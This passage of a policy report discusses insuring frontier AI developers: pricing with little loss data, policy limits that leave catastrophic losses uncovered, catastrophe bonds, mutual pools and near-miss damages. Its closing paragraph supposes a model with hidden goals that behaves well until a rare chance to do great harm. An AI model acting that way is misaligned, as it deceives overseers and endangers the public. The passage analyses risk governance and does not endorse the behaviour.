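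Insurers struggle to set accurate prices when they have little data on past losses. Weil replies that they need only a price at which they are willing to sell cover, pointing out that they insured satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses and formed pools to cover nuclear reactors that had never melted down. But a willingness to sell cover doesn't show that the price is accurate. If serious claims are rare, an insurer that charges too little may win customers for years before it learns of its mistake.

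More data would help, and CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation. It also wants the government to license IVOs so that insurers can find out what their customers are doing. Licensing is compatible with Weil's proposal if the insurer, rather than the developer, chooses and pays the IVO. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the federal government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for severe AI risks.

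Insurance also depends on liability. If courts rarely make developers pay, claims will be low however much harm the models do, and there will be little reward for preventing it. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) argues that courts are slow and poorly equipped for AI cases, most of which settle without an expert investigation.

### Losses that nobody could pay

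A policy also limits how much of a disaster's cost the insurer bears. In the accident example, safety work lowered the chance of a $1 billion loss from 6% to 1%. If an insurer covered only $300 million of that loss, its expected claims would fall from $18 million to $3 million. Even if the insurer passed the whole saving on to the developer, the developer would save $15 million by doing work that costs $30 million. The policy would have to cover at least $600 million for the discount alone to pay for the work.

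No realistic insurance policy would be large enough to cover the worst disasters. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and that an AI catastrophe could cost as much. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of such a loss amounts to $1.6 billion a year in expected damage, but it would add only $30,000 a year to the expected claims on a $300 million policy. Like the insurer, the developer has little reason to care about losses above the policy limit, because it would already be bankrupt. According to Lawfare, the victims then bear those losses, and competition between developers adds to the pressure to neglect safety.

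Several proposals would put more money at risk. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance with an industry pool and federal cover for extreme losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurred. The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt, and the payments investors demanded would show how risky they thought the developer was.

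Trout and colleagues propose a mutual insurer that puts the leading AI companies' money at stake, enforces standards and has members review one another's incidents. Weil suggests similar shared liability, based on the American law that makes every nuclear reactor operator contribute after a serious accident at any reactor. If six developers split a $1 billion loss equally, each would pay about $167 million, so each would have reason to watch the others. But the developer that caused the accident would also pay only a sixth of the damage. The pool would have to charge riskier members more, and members might resist giving it enough access to tell which of them were riskier.

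Weil also proposes making developers pay extra damages after a near miss. Suppose a careless practice led to 100 minor incidents for every $1 trillion catastrophe. Adding $10 billion to the damages for each minor incident would make the developer face the full expected cost before the catastrophe happened. But a court would find that ratio very hard to estimate.

Weil accepts that insurance premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some direct government oversight. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents, mostly reduce extreme risks too. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, because the weak safeguards and failed containment behind it could also lead to a much worse incident.

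The overlap is smaller for hidden goals. A model that behaved well until it had a rare chance to do great harm would lead to few ordinary claims, and its developer might pay low premiums for years. An insurer with a $300 million policy limit would have little reason to pay for the deep inspection that might reveal such a goal, so a government that wanted the inspection done would probably have to require it.
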